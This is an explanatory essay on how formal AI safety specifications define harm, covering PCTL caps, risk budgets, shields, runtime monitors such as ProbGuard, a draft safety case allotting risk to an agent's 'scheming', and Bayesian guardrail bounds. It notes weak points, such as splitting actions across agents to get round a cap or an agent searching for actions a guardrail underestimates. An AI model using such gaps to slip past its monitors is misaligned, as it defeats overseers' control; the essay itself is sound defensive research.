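# Absolute and comparative definitions of harm in formal AI safety specifications

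## What a harm predicate is and how a verifier uses it

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects or actions of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers routinely write such specifications for robots, drones and medical-device software, where "never collide" or "stay inside this region" often covers most of what matters. For an AI system that advises people or treats patients, the specification must also define harm. An absolute definition rules out an outcome or a kind of action outright. A comparative definition counts something as harm only if it is worse than a baseline, such as what would have happened had the system done nothing. The two definitions can classify the same act differently, so the choice between them determines which behaviour a proof of safety allows.

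### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a framework for proofs of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that ordinary testing finds failures without showing that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Their framework is meant to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

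The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. It returns a set because modellers cannot always assign exact probabilities to events, especially human behaviour. The verifier must therefore check the system against every distribution in the set.

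The safety specification takes the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions, given what it has seen and done so far) and the world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. That number might be the probability that nobody is poisoned over the next year. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on a bounded scale because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, leaving the system nothing further to optimise, whereas an unbounded reward can always be increased.

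The verifier computes or estimates the number. Its output can be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges as computing time grows. The system passes if the result falls within permitted limits. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave those limits to collective deliberation.

The harm predicate is the part of the specification that returns true when harm has occurred. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set drug doses. The world model describes how death depends on dose, the harm predicate is "the patient dies within thirty days", and the specification requires the probability of such a death to stay below one in a thousand. A verifier could correctly prove that the system meets this requirement even if its doses destroy the patient's kidneys or kill on day thirty-one. More computing time would not expose the gap, because the verifier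 checks the predicate as written.

Errors in the world model are easier to allow for than omissions in the harm predicate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% and n is 100, this bound is about 90%. The bound doesn't account for a predicate that leaves out a kind of injury, since the system may cause that injury every time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, as one partial remedy.

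Harm is hard to specify formally. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. The word "harm" is also vague, and in some edge cases people dispute whether anyone was harmed.

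The natural response is to use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. The proxy is then subject to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system that plans well searches among many policies, and some of those that score best may do so because the proxy no longer matches the harm they cause. So a predicate that is good enough for a weak system may fail for a strong one.

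### Four kinds of predicate

Some specifications don't use the word "harm". The easy early targets listed by Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. Both requirements are absolute predicates, meaning that they don't refer to any alternative course of events.

An absolute predicate can apply to states of the world or to the system's actions. An *outcome prohibition* sets H(s) = 1 whenever the state s lies in a forbidden set F, and the specification usually caps the probability of ever entering F. An *action rule* sets H(a) = 1 whenever the action a lies in a forbidden set B, regardless of its consequences. For example, "No outbreak begins with a sequence from this machine" is an outcome prohibition, and a verifier needs a model of laboratories and epidemics to check it. "The machine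 never prints a sequence on this list" is an action rule, which a verifier can check with a model of little more than the machine itself.

Comparative predicates need a baseline. The most common is a default action, written ā, which is something the system could have done instead, often nothing. *Excess risk* is the probability of harm after the action minus its probability after the default action, P(harm after a) − P(harm after ā). *Counterfactual harm* is how much worse off a person is after the action than the same person would have been after the default action, in the same circumstances. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) put this definition into mathematical form in *Counterfactual harm*. If survival is the only outcome that matters, expected counterfactual harm is P(Y_a = 0, Y_ā = 1), the probability that a person dies after action a and would have lived after ā. The baseline can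 also be a level of wellbeing that a person may expect, which *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) calls "default utility".

### The quarrel in philosophy

Philosophers had been arguing about the same choice for some time. The dominant view is the counterfactual comparative account. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) formulates it as the view that an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur.

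Much of the comparative account's appeal comes from cases like surgery. A surgeon cuts open a patient's abdomen to remove a swollen appendix, leaving the patient in pain for days. Without the operation, the patient would have suffered worse pain and died. It seems odd to call the operation a harm, and the comparative account explains why it is not one.

The comparative account has problems with omissions and preemption. In the standard omission case, from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him. This seems wrong to Bradley, because Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. In a preemption case, one cause does the damage that another would otherwise have done. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee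 camp when a rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone had not bombed the camp, but most people would still say that the drone harmed them.

Hanna thinks the account can answer both objections. If the Joker harms Robin by depriving him of the clubs, then Batman's change of mind, which has the same effect on Robin, harms him too, if only slightly. Hanna suggests that people resist this because they tend to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong. To handle preemption, Hanna distinguishes harm overall from harm in some respect.

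Non-comparative accounts define harm without comparing the outcome to what would otherwise have happened. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) considers a lax policy on radioactive waste that will cause cancers and deformities decades from now. The policy will also change where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which people are born. The victims are not worse off than they would have been, because without the policy they would not exist. Harman thinks the policy plainly harms them anyway, and concludes that causing pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity is harming, whatever the alternative was. On this account, the surgeon who removes an appendix also harms the patient, but the operation is permissible because the reasons against leaving the appendix in are stronger. A specification that prohibited bodily damage without weighing these reasons would stop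 the operation.

Harman also has a fallback for readers who think "bad" always means "worse than something". The comparison can be with a healthy bodily state, which stays the same whatever else the agent might have done.

In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) starts from the idea that preventing a harm generally seems to matter more than providing a benefit of similar size. This is hard to explain if harm is only a move down a scale and benefit a move up the same scale. Shiffrin instead looks for something distinctive in the harmed condition, and finds it in a serious clash or gulf between that condition and the person's will.

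Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, gives counterexamples to this whole family. Someone who breaks an unconscious person's arm and then restores it has harmed that person without acting against any will that was active at the time. A genius left with average intelligence by a brain injury is harmed, though average intelligence is not a bad state to be in. In the case most relevant to a safety specification, a magician gives a person who has lost an arm a new one that aches and often falls asleep. On Harman's view, the magician has harmed this person by causing them to have a mediocre arm. Rabenberg concludes that whether someone was harmed depends on how a state came about as well as on the state itself. An absolute predicate on states faces the same objection whenever the people it covers start out badly off.

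De Villiers-Botha (2018) reports in *Harm* that Bradley considers the comparative account the most plausible one available but still thinks it fails because of omission and preemption. Since no rival account had gained currency either, Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with "more well-behaved notions". Others have tried to combine the comparative and absolute accounts. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, counts a loss of wellbeing as one sort of harm and the presence of ill-being as another.

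Beckers and colleagues quote Bradley's verdict but don't follow it. They argue that a human doctor or driver can rely on an informal understanding of harm, but an autonomous system has none, so someone has to define harm for it. They also counted more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the EU's AI Act. Still, an engineer who replaces "harmed" in the brief with "dead" or "infected" in the specification is following something like Bradley's advice. The comparative definitions are attempts to preserve the original concept, and they require more complex mathematics.

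### What will happen, and what would have happened

That mathematics is the structural causal model: a set of equations giving each variable from its causes and random noise. A small example has two variables. Let A be 1 if a patient takes a drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient lives and 0 if the patient dies. The noise, E, stands for everything else about the patient that bears on survival. Nobody observes it, and it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Here are two candidate equations for Y:

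- *Inert drug:* Y = E. The drug makes no difference to anyone.
- *Reversing drug:* Y = E without the drug, and Y = 1 − E with it. The drug saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived.

To predict what an action will do, one intervenes on A, which means setting it to the chosen value regardless of what normally determines it, and then computes Y. Under either equation, half the patients would survive with the drug and half would survive without it. The drug's excess risk is therefore zero in both models, and a randomised trial could not distinguish them, however large it was.

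For a patient who took the drug and died, the calculation of what would have happened without it uses the known facts to work out E, sets A to 0, and recomputes Y with the same E. If the drug is inert, E must have been 0, and the patient would have died anyway. If it is the reversing drug, E must have been 1, and the patient would have lived. The expected counterfactual harm of the drug is 0 in the first model and one half in the second.

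No experiment observes the same patient both treated and untreated at the same moment, so, as Richens and colleagues stress, data alone cannot settle such questions. The answer depends on the equations, which are assumptions about how the drug works. A verifier can check outcome prohibitions and excess risk using a world model that maps states and actions to probabilities of what comes next. Such a model does not generally determine counterfactual harm unless the modeller has also specified the noise in it.

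### Two treatments for one disease

Richens and colleagues open with a medical case that separates the definitions cleanly, and it recurs in the sections that follow. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, in whom the disease runs its usual course, so that half of them die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. For every hundred patients, on average:

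| | Cured by treatment | Recover unaided | Die of the disease | Killed by treatment | Total dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Treatment 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A register that recorded only survival would show eighty patients alive and twenty dead under either treatment.

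## Forbidding an outcome: which states, what probability, over how long

Before a verifier can check an outcome prohibition, someone has to choose the harmful states, a cap on the probability of reaching them, and the period the cap covers. For the hospital's dosing system, the cap was a one-in-a-thousand probability of death within thirty days.

### One specification in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for stating how likely a course of events may be. Dalrymple and colleagues name it as one way to express a safety specification. In the notation of PRISM, a program that checks such statements against a model, the hospital's requirement is:

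`P<0.001 [ F<=30 "dead" ]`

This formula means "the probability that the patient is dead at some point within the next thirty steps is less than 0.001", where each step is one day. The F is the logic's symbol for "eventually" and is unrelated to the forbidden set F. `"dead"` is a label that the modeller attaches to certain states. An equivalent formula uses G for "always" and an exclamation mark for "not": `P>0.999 [ G<=30 !"dead" ]`.

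Some models leave choices open without giving them probabilities. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, a property of this kind must then hold for every possible way of making those choices. A modeller can therefore build the dosing system's own policy into the model and leave open only what nobody can predict, such as how promptly a nurse responds. The probability cap must then hold even for the worst response times the model allows.

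The check works backwards from the end of the period. Let p_k(s) be the highest probability of death within k days from state s. If the patient is already dead in s, p_k(s) is 1 for every k. For every other state, p_0(s) is 0. For each larger k, the program averages p_{k−1} over the possible next states for each choice available in s, weighting each state by its probability, and sets p_k(s) to the largest average. After thirty rounds, it compares p_30 for the starting state with 0.001. This method assumes the transition probabilities are known, and the next section covers the common case where they aren't.

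PCTL statements can also be nested. `P>=0.99 [ G<=30 P<=0.1 [ F<=1 "dead" ] ]` means that, with probability at least 0.99, the patient's chance of dying by the next day stays at or below 0.1 throughout the thirty days. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) identifies a broad class of safety requirements, some of them nested like this one, that a controller can enforce by checking an inequality at each transition, as long as the model's state includes some extra bookkeeping.

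So far, few people write specifications like this for agents built on language models. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends them and gives the example that the probability of accessing data without prior authentication should be less than 0.01. Only one of the studies it covers treats safety as a probability.

### Which states count as harmful

That one study is *ProbGuard* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, who built a monitor for household agents and self-driving cars. They leave the definition of "unsafe" to experts in each domain, who choose a handful of true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". For each situation, the monitor records only which of these statements are true, so it cannot detect anything they leave out.

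Some rules depend on how long something lasts, such as a rule that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A snapshot of the kitchen doesn't show whether the agent has broken this rule, so the state also needs a clock. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a general construction for any rule whose every breach can be recognised from a finite sequence of events by a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The construction adds the machine's current internal state to the state of the world, which turns the rule into an ordinary set of forbidden states. In one experiment, on the video game Seaquest, a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within thirty steps, and the machine for that rule has 31 states. An outcome prohibition can therefore cover sequences of events as well as conditions at a single moment, but this requires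 a larger model.

For a company deploying a general-purpose agent, the list has to cover much more. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for a fictional robotics firm, RobotCorp. The firm wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. The draft defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. This definition replaces the phrase "severe harm", which an earlier Google DeepMind safety case had left undefined and which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion.

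The new definition can be checked, but its thresholds give odd results. If "casualty" includes the injured, a robot that bruises two workers may have caused unacceptable harm, but one that crushes a single worker's hand has not. Barrett and colleagues compared the case with guidance on human insiders and noticed that the case puts little emphasis on the disclosure of commercial secrets. Under its definition, a leak costing $9 million would not count as unacceptable harm.

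### Can the list be complete?

Gaps like these might be ordinary drafting errors. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that they are unavoidable, and that no formal specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) is the average number of bits needed to say whether a state is harmful. The mutual information I(O; I) is how many of those bits the specification supplies. Young's theorem is that whenever the standard of harm lies outside the specification,

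I(O; I) < H(O).

In the proof sketch, O contains information that the specification lacks, because O is external to it. Perfect capture would contradict this, because it would require the specification to determine O completely.

The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. By definition, I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I), where H(O | I) is the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known. The theorem holds exactly when H(O | I) is above zero, and judging harm from outside the system does not guarantee that. In a toy world with four equally likely states, two of which an outside judge considers harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that lists those two states provides the full bit, so H(O | I) is zero even though the judge is outside the system.

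Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more danger. In the toy world, a specification that mistakenly listed the two harmless states would get a perfect score of 1, because mutual information measures only whether one classification determines the other. A specification that forbade all four states would score 0, even though it would permit no harm.

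Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" predicates, which aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. Such a predicate forbids every harmful state and some harmless ones. It fails Young's test of completeness but still protects people, though it also bars the system from doing some useful things.

A weaker claim of Young's still holds. Showing that a list of harms has missed something requires a definition of harm that doesn't come from the list, and nobody has written one for an open-ended system. People also revise what they count as harm. Young's example is that emotional harm was added to robot ethics only later. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, and concedes that the proof rests on assumptions about formal systems that others could challenge. The risk of unlisted harms is a good reason for caution with chatbots,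 but a weaker one with a machine whose only dangerous product is a pathogen.

### Why not a cap of zero

A cap of zero on the probability of a hospital patient's death would rule out every policy, because the patient has some chance of dying after any dose, including no dose. The same problem arises when Wang and colleagues learn a model from data. They estimate the probability of each transition by counting how often it occurs in recorded runs, and they add one imaginary occurrence to every physically possible transition so that an event missing from a small sample doesn't count as impossible. Every unsafe state that the agent can reach by possible transitions then has a positive probability, and a cap of zero rules out everything the agent might do.

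A probability limit of zero is workable in a closed system, where the model excludes the failure. For example, a login procedure can be proved never to admit anyone without credentials. Elsewhere the limit must be above zero. Forbidding only what is certain to cause harm would be no use, since almost nothing is certain. Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolutist theories, which forbid certain acts whatever good they would do. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses a strategy called "discounting", under which an agent ignores sufficiently small chances of violating a duty, so that absolutist theories can guide action under risk.

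How small is sufficiently small? RobotCorp's target is a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the coding agent causes unacceptable harm over the next three months. Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance between branches of the argument:

| Source of harm | Permitted probability |
|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| – agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
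| – agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 |

"Scheming" here means covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with the company's. The branches add up to the total only if each possible accident belongs to exactly one of them, so the draft assigns an accident with several causes to the branch for its dominant cause. Barrett and colleagues say they have not tested this rule on such accidents.

The division fails at the next level. Scheming could do harm through the software in the robots or through the agent's direct actions on company systems, and the draft has not yet set how to split scheming's share between the two. It currently allows the software route all of it, 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for direct action. A more basic problem, which the draft lists among its open defects, is that nobody derived the top-level figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything. It may be a sensible target, but a proof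 that the system met it would be only as meaningful as the choice of that figure.

The cap also affects how early and how often a safeguard intervenes. In the stove example from Wang and colleagues, the monitor predicts a 0.14 probability that the agent will break the rule. This exceeds the permitted 0.1, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's instructions. Across their household tasks, such warnings cut unsafe behaviour by about 65%, while the agent completed about 80% as many tasks as before. A strict version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by about 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. In one simulated car crash, a monitor raised the alarm 12.6 seconds ahead when the permitted probability of collision was 0.7, and 38.7 seconds ahead when it was 0.3.

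A single cap on probability also doesn't account for the size of the disaster. If the forbidden outcome is "any death", a 0.0005 chance of one death and a 0.0005 chance of a thousand deaths both satisfy a cap of 0.001. A limit on the expected number of deaths would separate them, since the expected numbers are 0.0005 and 0.5. If the expected number of deaths is at most 0.001, so is the probability of at least one death, but the reverse isn't true. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the two kinds of constraint as related but not equivalent. Another remedy is a series of caps that are tighter for larger accidents, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a societal risk curve.

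### How long the cap lasts

If a system has an independent probability q of failing at each step, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1 and n = 25, that is about 0.93. To keep the total to 0.1 over those 25 steps, the risk at each step must be no more than 1 − 0.9^(1/25), or about 0.0042. A specification that reads "the risk shall not exceed 0.1" without a time span could mean 0.1 at each step or 0.1 over all 25 steps, and the first permits more than twenty times as much risk per step as the second.

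Leaving the time span unlimited doesn't help, because if the risk at every step stays above some fixed positive number, the total probability approaches 1 and eventually exceeds any cap below 1. Every patient eventually dies, so no medical treatment can satisfy `P<0.001 [ F "dead" ]`, which sets no limit on the number of days.

The claim in RobotCorp's draft safety case covers what the agent does over three months, but it includes harm over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. This is sensible, because a fault written in March may injure someone years later. However, the risk accumulates each time the claim is renewed. If the company exactly meets its target in each of forty successive quarters, and the risks are independent, the chance of unacceptable harm from those ten years of coding is about 0.4%.

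A system that acts step by step needs a way to divide its total allowance ε among the steps, and Goodall and Belardinelli compare several. Their method is a *shield*, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and substitutes a safer one where necessary. The shield computes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the proposed action and a cautious backup policy takes over from then on. If that probability exceeds the current step's limit, the backup policy acts instead. The total probability of reaching an unsafe state stays within ε if the step limits sum to at most ε and the backup policy alone would keep it within ε from the start.

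The simplest rule divides ε equally among the steps. With ε = 0.1 and 25 steps, each step gets 0.004, slightly less than the 0.0042 above because this rule doesn't rely on independence. Goodall and Belardinelli find equal shares typically over-cautious. For example, the shield would block a plan with one step at a risk of 0.05 and 24 steps at no risk, even though its total risk is well below 0.1. For tasks with no fixed end, they suggest limits that shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, such as 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) at step t. The first step then gets about 0.061 and the tenth about 0.0006.

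A running budget wastes less of the allowance, provided it is updated correctly. Goodall and Belardinelli subtract only the immediate risk of each step, then divide by the probability of surviving that step. Suppose the allowance is 0.1, and the agent starts a plan with a total risk of 0.08, of which 0.03 falls on the first step. If the first step goes well, the rest of the plan carries a risk of (0.08 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 0.052. The remaining budget is (0.1 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 0.072, which is enough for the agent to finish. Subtracting the full 0.08 at the start would leave only 0.02, and the shield would stop a plan it had just approved because it had counted the future risk twice.

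They also tested their method on four small simulated tasks with known probabilities, comparing it with an earlier shield that divides risk among the possible next states. Their method earned more reward on all four tasks. It met the required safety level on three. On the fourth, its measured safety level was 0.951 instead of the required 0.96, which they attribute to sampling error.

### Two acts that each pass

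Philosophers have used the same arithmetic to object to probability thresholds in general. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether the skier means to do it, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier. Suppose morality absolutely forbids killing the innocent, but only when the probability of innocence is above some threshold, say 0.1.

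If there is a second skier on another slope, above another ten people, and each skier has an independent 0.08 chance of being innocent, the prohibition applies to neither shot alone. But it does apply to the pair, because the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 0.154. This is a contradiction if the agent has a duty to rescue each group, since it then ought to fire each shot but ought not to fire both. If the agent is only permitted to fire each shot, there is no contradiction, just as a person with ten pounds may buy either of two ten-pound books but not both.

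Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if likely enough to be innocent, but the pair has no separate claim. The probability that at least one of them is innocent is therefore the wrong number to compare with the threshold.

This reply works for a cap that a hospital applies to each patient. If ten thousand patients each face a 0.001 risk of death from their dose, at least one death is almost certain, yet the hospital may have treated every patient acceptably. The reply works poorly where one failure harms everybody. If two laboratory machines each carry a 0.08 risk of starting a pandemic, the same people are exposed to both, and they have good reason to care about the combined risk of 0.154.

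A PCTL specification avoids the contradiction differently, by capping the total risk of a whole policy over a stated period. A policy of firing both shots has a total risk of 0.154 and fails. Firing one shot passes, but a running risk budget then has only (0.1 − 0.08)/0.92 left, about 0.022, which is too little for the second. Two identical acts therefore get different verdicts depending on which comes first, and the second group of ten dies because the first shot used most of the budget.

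Giving each shot to a different agent with its own cap would also get around the budget. The combined risk can exceed the cap even when nobody intends to cheat. If a thousand companies each met RobotCorp's 1-in-10,000 target exactly, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one unacceptable accident per quarter would be about 9.5%. A cap on an outcome therefore has to specify whose actions count toward it, and for harms that spread, a cap for each system is not enough.

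### The two treatments under a cap

In the case from Richens and colleagues, half of untreated patients die, and a fifth die under either treatment. A cap on the probability of death gives these verdicts:

| Cap on death | No treatment (0.5) | Treatment 1 (0.2) | Treatment 2 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.25 | fails | passes | passes |
| 0.5 | passes | passes | passes |

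With a cap of 0.1, every action open to the doctor is unacceptable, and the specification doesn't determine which one to choose (a later section discusses this). With a cap of 0.25, the doctor must treat the patient, which seems right, but may use either treatment. No other cap would separate the treatments, because the probability of death is the same under both, even though Treatment 2 kills a fifth of the people who take it and Treatment 1 kills nobody.

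The writer could instead change the set of states. If Treatment 2 kills by poisoning, and a pathologist can tell poisoning from the disease, the forbidden outcome could be "dead of poisoning". Its probability is then 0 under Treatment 1 and 0.2 under Treatment 2, so a cap of 0.1 allows the first and rejects the second, as most doctors would want. But the probability is also 0 if the patient is left untreated, so the cap allows that too, despite a one-in-two chance of death. Requiring both caps, 0.1 on poisoning and 0.25 on death from any cause, leaves only Treatment 1. That is the right answer for this disease, but the 0.25 works only because it falls between the death rates with and without treatment. If a disease killed 90% of untreated patients and 40% of those on the best available drug, the same cap would reject the drug.

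## Bounding the probability of harm when the true theory of the world is unknown

A program like PRISM can check a cap on deaths only if someone supplies the probability of each transition. A hospital that wants to use a new dose rarely knows those probabilities. It has records of earlier patients, and several *theories* of how the drug works, each a candidate world model, may fit them. If one theory puts the risk of death at 1% and another at 60%, a proof that relies on the 1% figure gives no guarantee if the other theory is true.

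Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory that is. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well, where one member is right but nobody knows which. A majority vote may go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority. But the highest probability of harm that any member gives is at least as high as the correct member's, so an action that is acceptable at that probability is also acceptable under the true theory.

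Theories are not equally plausible, and for almost any action someone can invent a theory in which that action ends in disaster. The mathematics is therefore about which theories to exclude when bounding the probability of harm.

### From a prior to a cautious theory

The calculation starts with a *prior*, which gives each theory τ a weight P(τ) before any data arrive. Each theory also gives a probability to the data D, written P_τ(D). The *posterior* is the theory's weight once the data are in, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the product of the two:

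P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P_τ(D).

Suppose the hospital has three theories about the new dose, and its data come from patients on lower doses. Harm is a yes-or-no event H, here death within thirty days.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of the data | Product | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Risky | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Deadly | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

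The method works with any yes-or-no definition of harm, as long as each theory gives a probability of H = 1 for each context x (the current situation and the action under consideration).

An obvious estimate is the average of the harm probabilities weighted by the posterior, which is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.062. A *guardrail* is a check at run time that blocks an action whose estimated harm is too high. A guardrail that used this average with a cap of 0.2 would allow the dose, even though the dose would kill six in ten patients if *Deadly* is the true theory.

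### The bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues first assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. To find a theory that is both plausible and cautious, they choose the τ̃ that maximises the posterior multiplied by the probability of harm. In the example, the products are 0.007 for *Mild*, 0.025 for *Risky* and 0.030 for *Deadly*, so τ̃ is *Deadly* and the estimate is 0.60.

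According to their Proposition 3.3, there is some number of observations N after which the true theory τ* never gives a higher probability of harm than τ̃ does. The proof relies on a classical theorem of Doob's, by which the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 as independent data accumulate. From some point on, then, no rival outweighs it. Writing h(τ) for the probability of harm under τ,

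P(τ* | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*).

The left-hand inequality holds because τ* has at least as much weight as τ̃, and the right-hand one because τ̃ maximises the product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

Before that point, the estimate can be too low. If *Deadly* were true but put the risk at 0.40 instead of 0.60, its product would be 0.020. *Risky* would then have the largest product, 0.025, so the estimate would be 0.10, a quarter of the real risk. The proposition gives no way to tell whether N has passed.

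The speed of convergence depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Each observation adds, on average, the relative entropy between the true theory and a rival to the logarithm of the odds for the true theory. If *Mild* is true, *Risky* is the rival, and the data are the fates of patients on the new dose, the relative entropy is about 0.071 per patient. A hundred patients would typically multiply the odds for *Mild* by about 1,250. But collecting these data requires giving patients the dose whose safety is in doubt, and if *Deadly* were true, about sixty of the hundred would die.

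Data from other doses can separate the theories only if the theories make different predictions about those doses. Proposition 3.3 assumes that any two theories give different distributions over the observations. It also assumes that the observations are independent, which is false for most agents that learn, because what they observe affects their later actions, and those actions affect what they observe next.

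### The bound for dependent data

Without those two assumptions, the posterior need not converge on the true theory, but the weight of the true theory is still unlikely ever to fall very far. Bengio and colleagues take this weaker property from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) and make it exact in Proposition 4.2. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior weight.

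The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight, 1/P(τ* | D). Suppose the true theory and one rival each have weight 0.5, so the inverse is 2. The next patient recovers with probability 0.8 under the true theory and 0.4 under the rival. If the patient recovers, the true theory's weight rises to 2/3 and the inverse falls to 1.5. If not, the weight falls to 1/4 and the inverse rises to 4. The average of the inverse is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as its starting value. In general, the inverse never increases on average, because the observations that most reduce the true theory's weight are improbable under that theory.

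Ville's inequality (1939) then completes the proof. If a non-negative quantity doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If holding a share never makes money on average, a buyer has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever multiplying the investment by ten.

The hospital's data have cut the weight of *Deadly* from its prior of 0.2 to 0.05. If *Deadly* is true, the chance of its weight ever falling to a quarter of its prior or less is at most 25%. That bound is too high for the hospital to ignore the possibility that *Deadly* is true.

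Proposition 4.3 turns this into a bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

h(τ*) ≤ max over τ of P(τ | D) · h(τ) / (δ · P(τ*)).

With infinitely many theories, the maximum becomes a least upper bound. The inequality holds because the true theory is one of the candidates on the right-hand side, and for it the ratio P(τ* | D) / (δ · P(τ*)) is at least 1. However, the resulting bound on the probability of harm is often useless. In the example, with δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.2 on the true theory, it is 0.030/0.01 = 3, which rules nothing out because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

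A better bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in a restricted set. With theories ranked by posterior weight, the set contains each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. According to Proposition 4.4, if α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the set always contains the true theory. This follows from Proposition 4.2, by which the true theory's weight stays at or above δ · P(τ*), and therefore above α, with the same probability. A weight of at least α is enough for inclusion because the combined weight never exceeds 1.

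Proposition 4.5 follows by the committee argument, with the implausible theories removed. Whenever the true theory τ* is among those kept, the highest probability of harm that any of them gives is at least h(τ*).

The bound holds for every action simultaneously, since it depends only on whether the true theory is in the set. An agent could therefore search a million actions for one whose harm the guardrail underestimates without making a failure more likely. Most proxies for harm fail under such a search. However, the bound requires computing the set exactly.

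### Which α the guarantee permits

In the hospital's example, *Mild* always stays in the set. *Risky* stays if 0.25 ≥ 0.95α, so for α up to about 0.26, and *Deadly* stays if 0.05 ≥ α. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.2, the guarantee requires α < 0.2δ:

| α | Theories kept | Bound on harm | Confidence guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Mild | 0.01 | none |
| 0.1 | Mild, Risky | 0.10 | just under 50% |
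| 0.04 | all three | 0.60 | just under 80% |
| 0.009 | all three | 0.60 | 95% |

With α = 0.1 and a cap of 0.2, the guardrail allows the dose. If *Deadly* is true, this is a disaster, but it doesn't violate the guarantee, which was for no better than even odds. With α = 0.04, the guardrail blocks the dose. But *Mild* has 70% of the posterior weight, so the hospital is probably refusing a treatment that would kill only one patient in a hundred.

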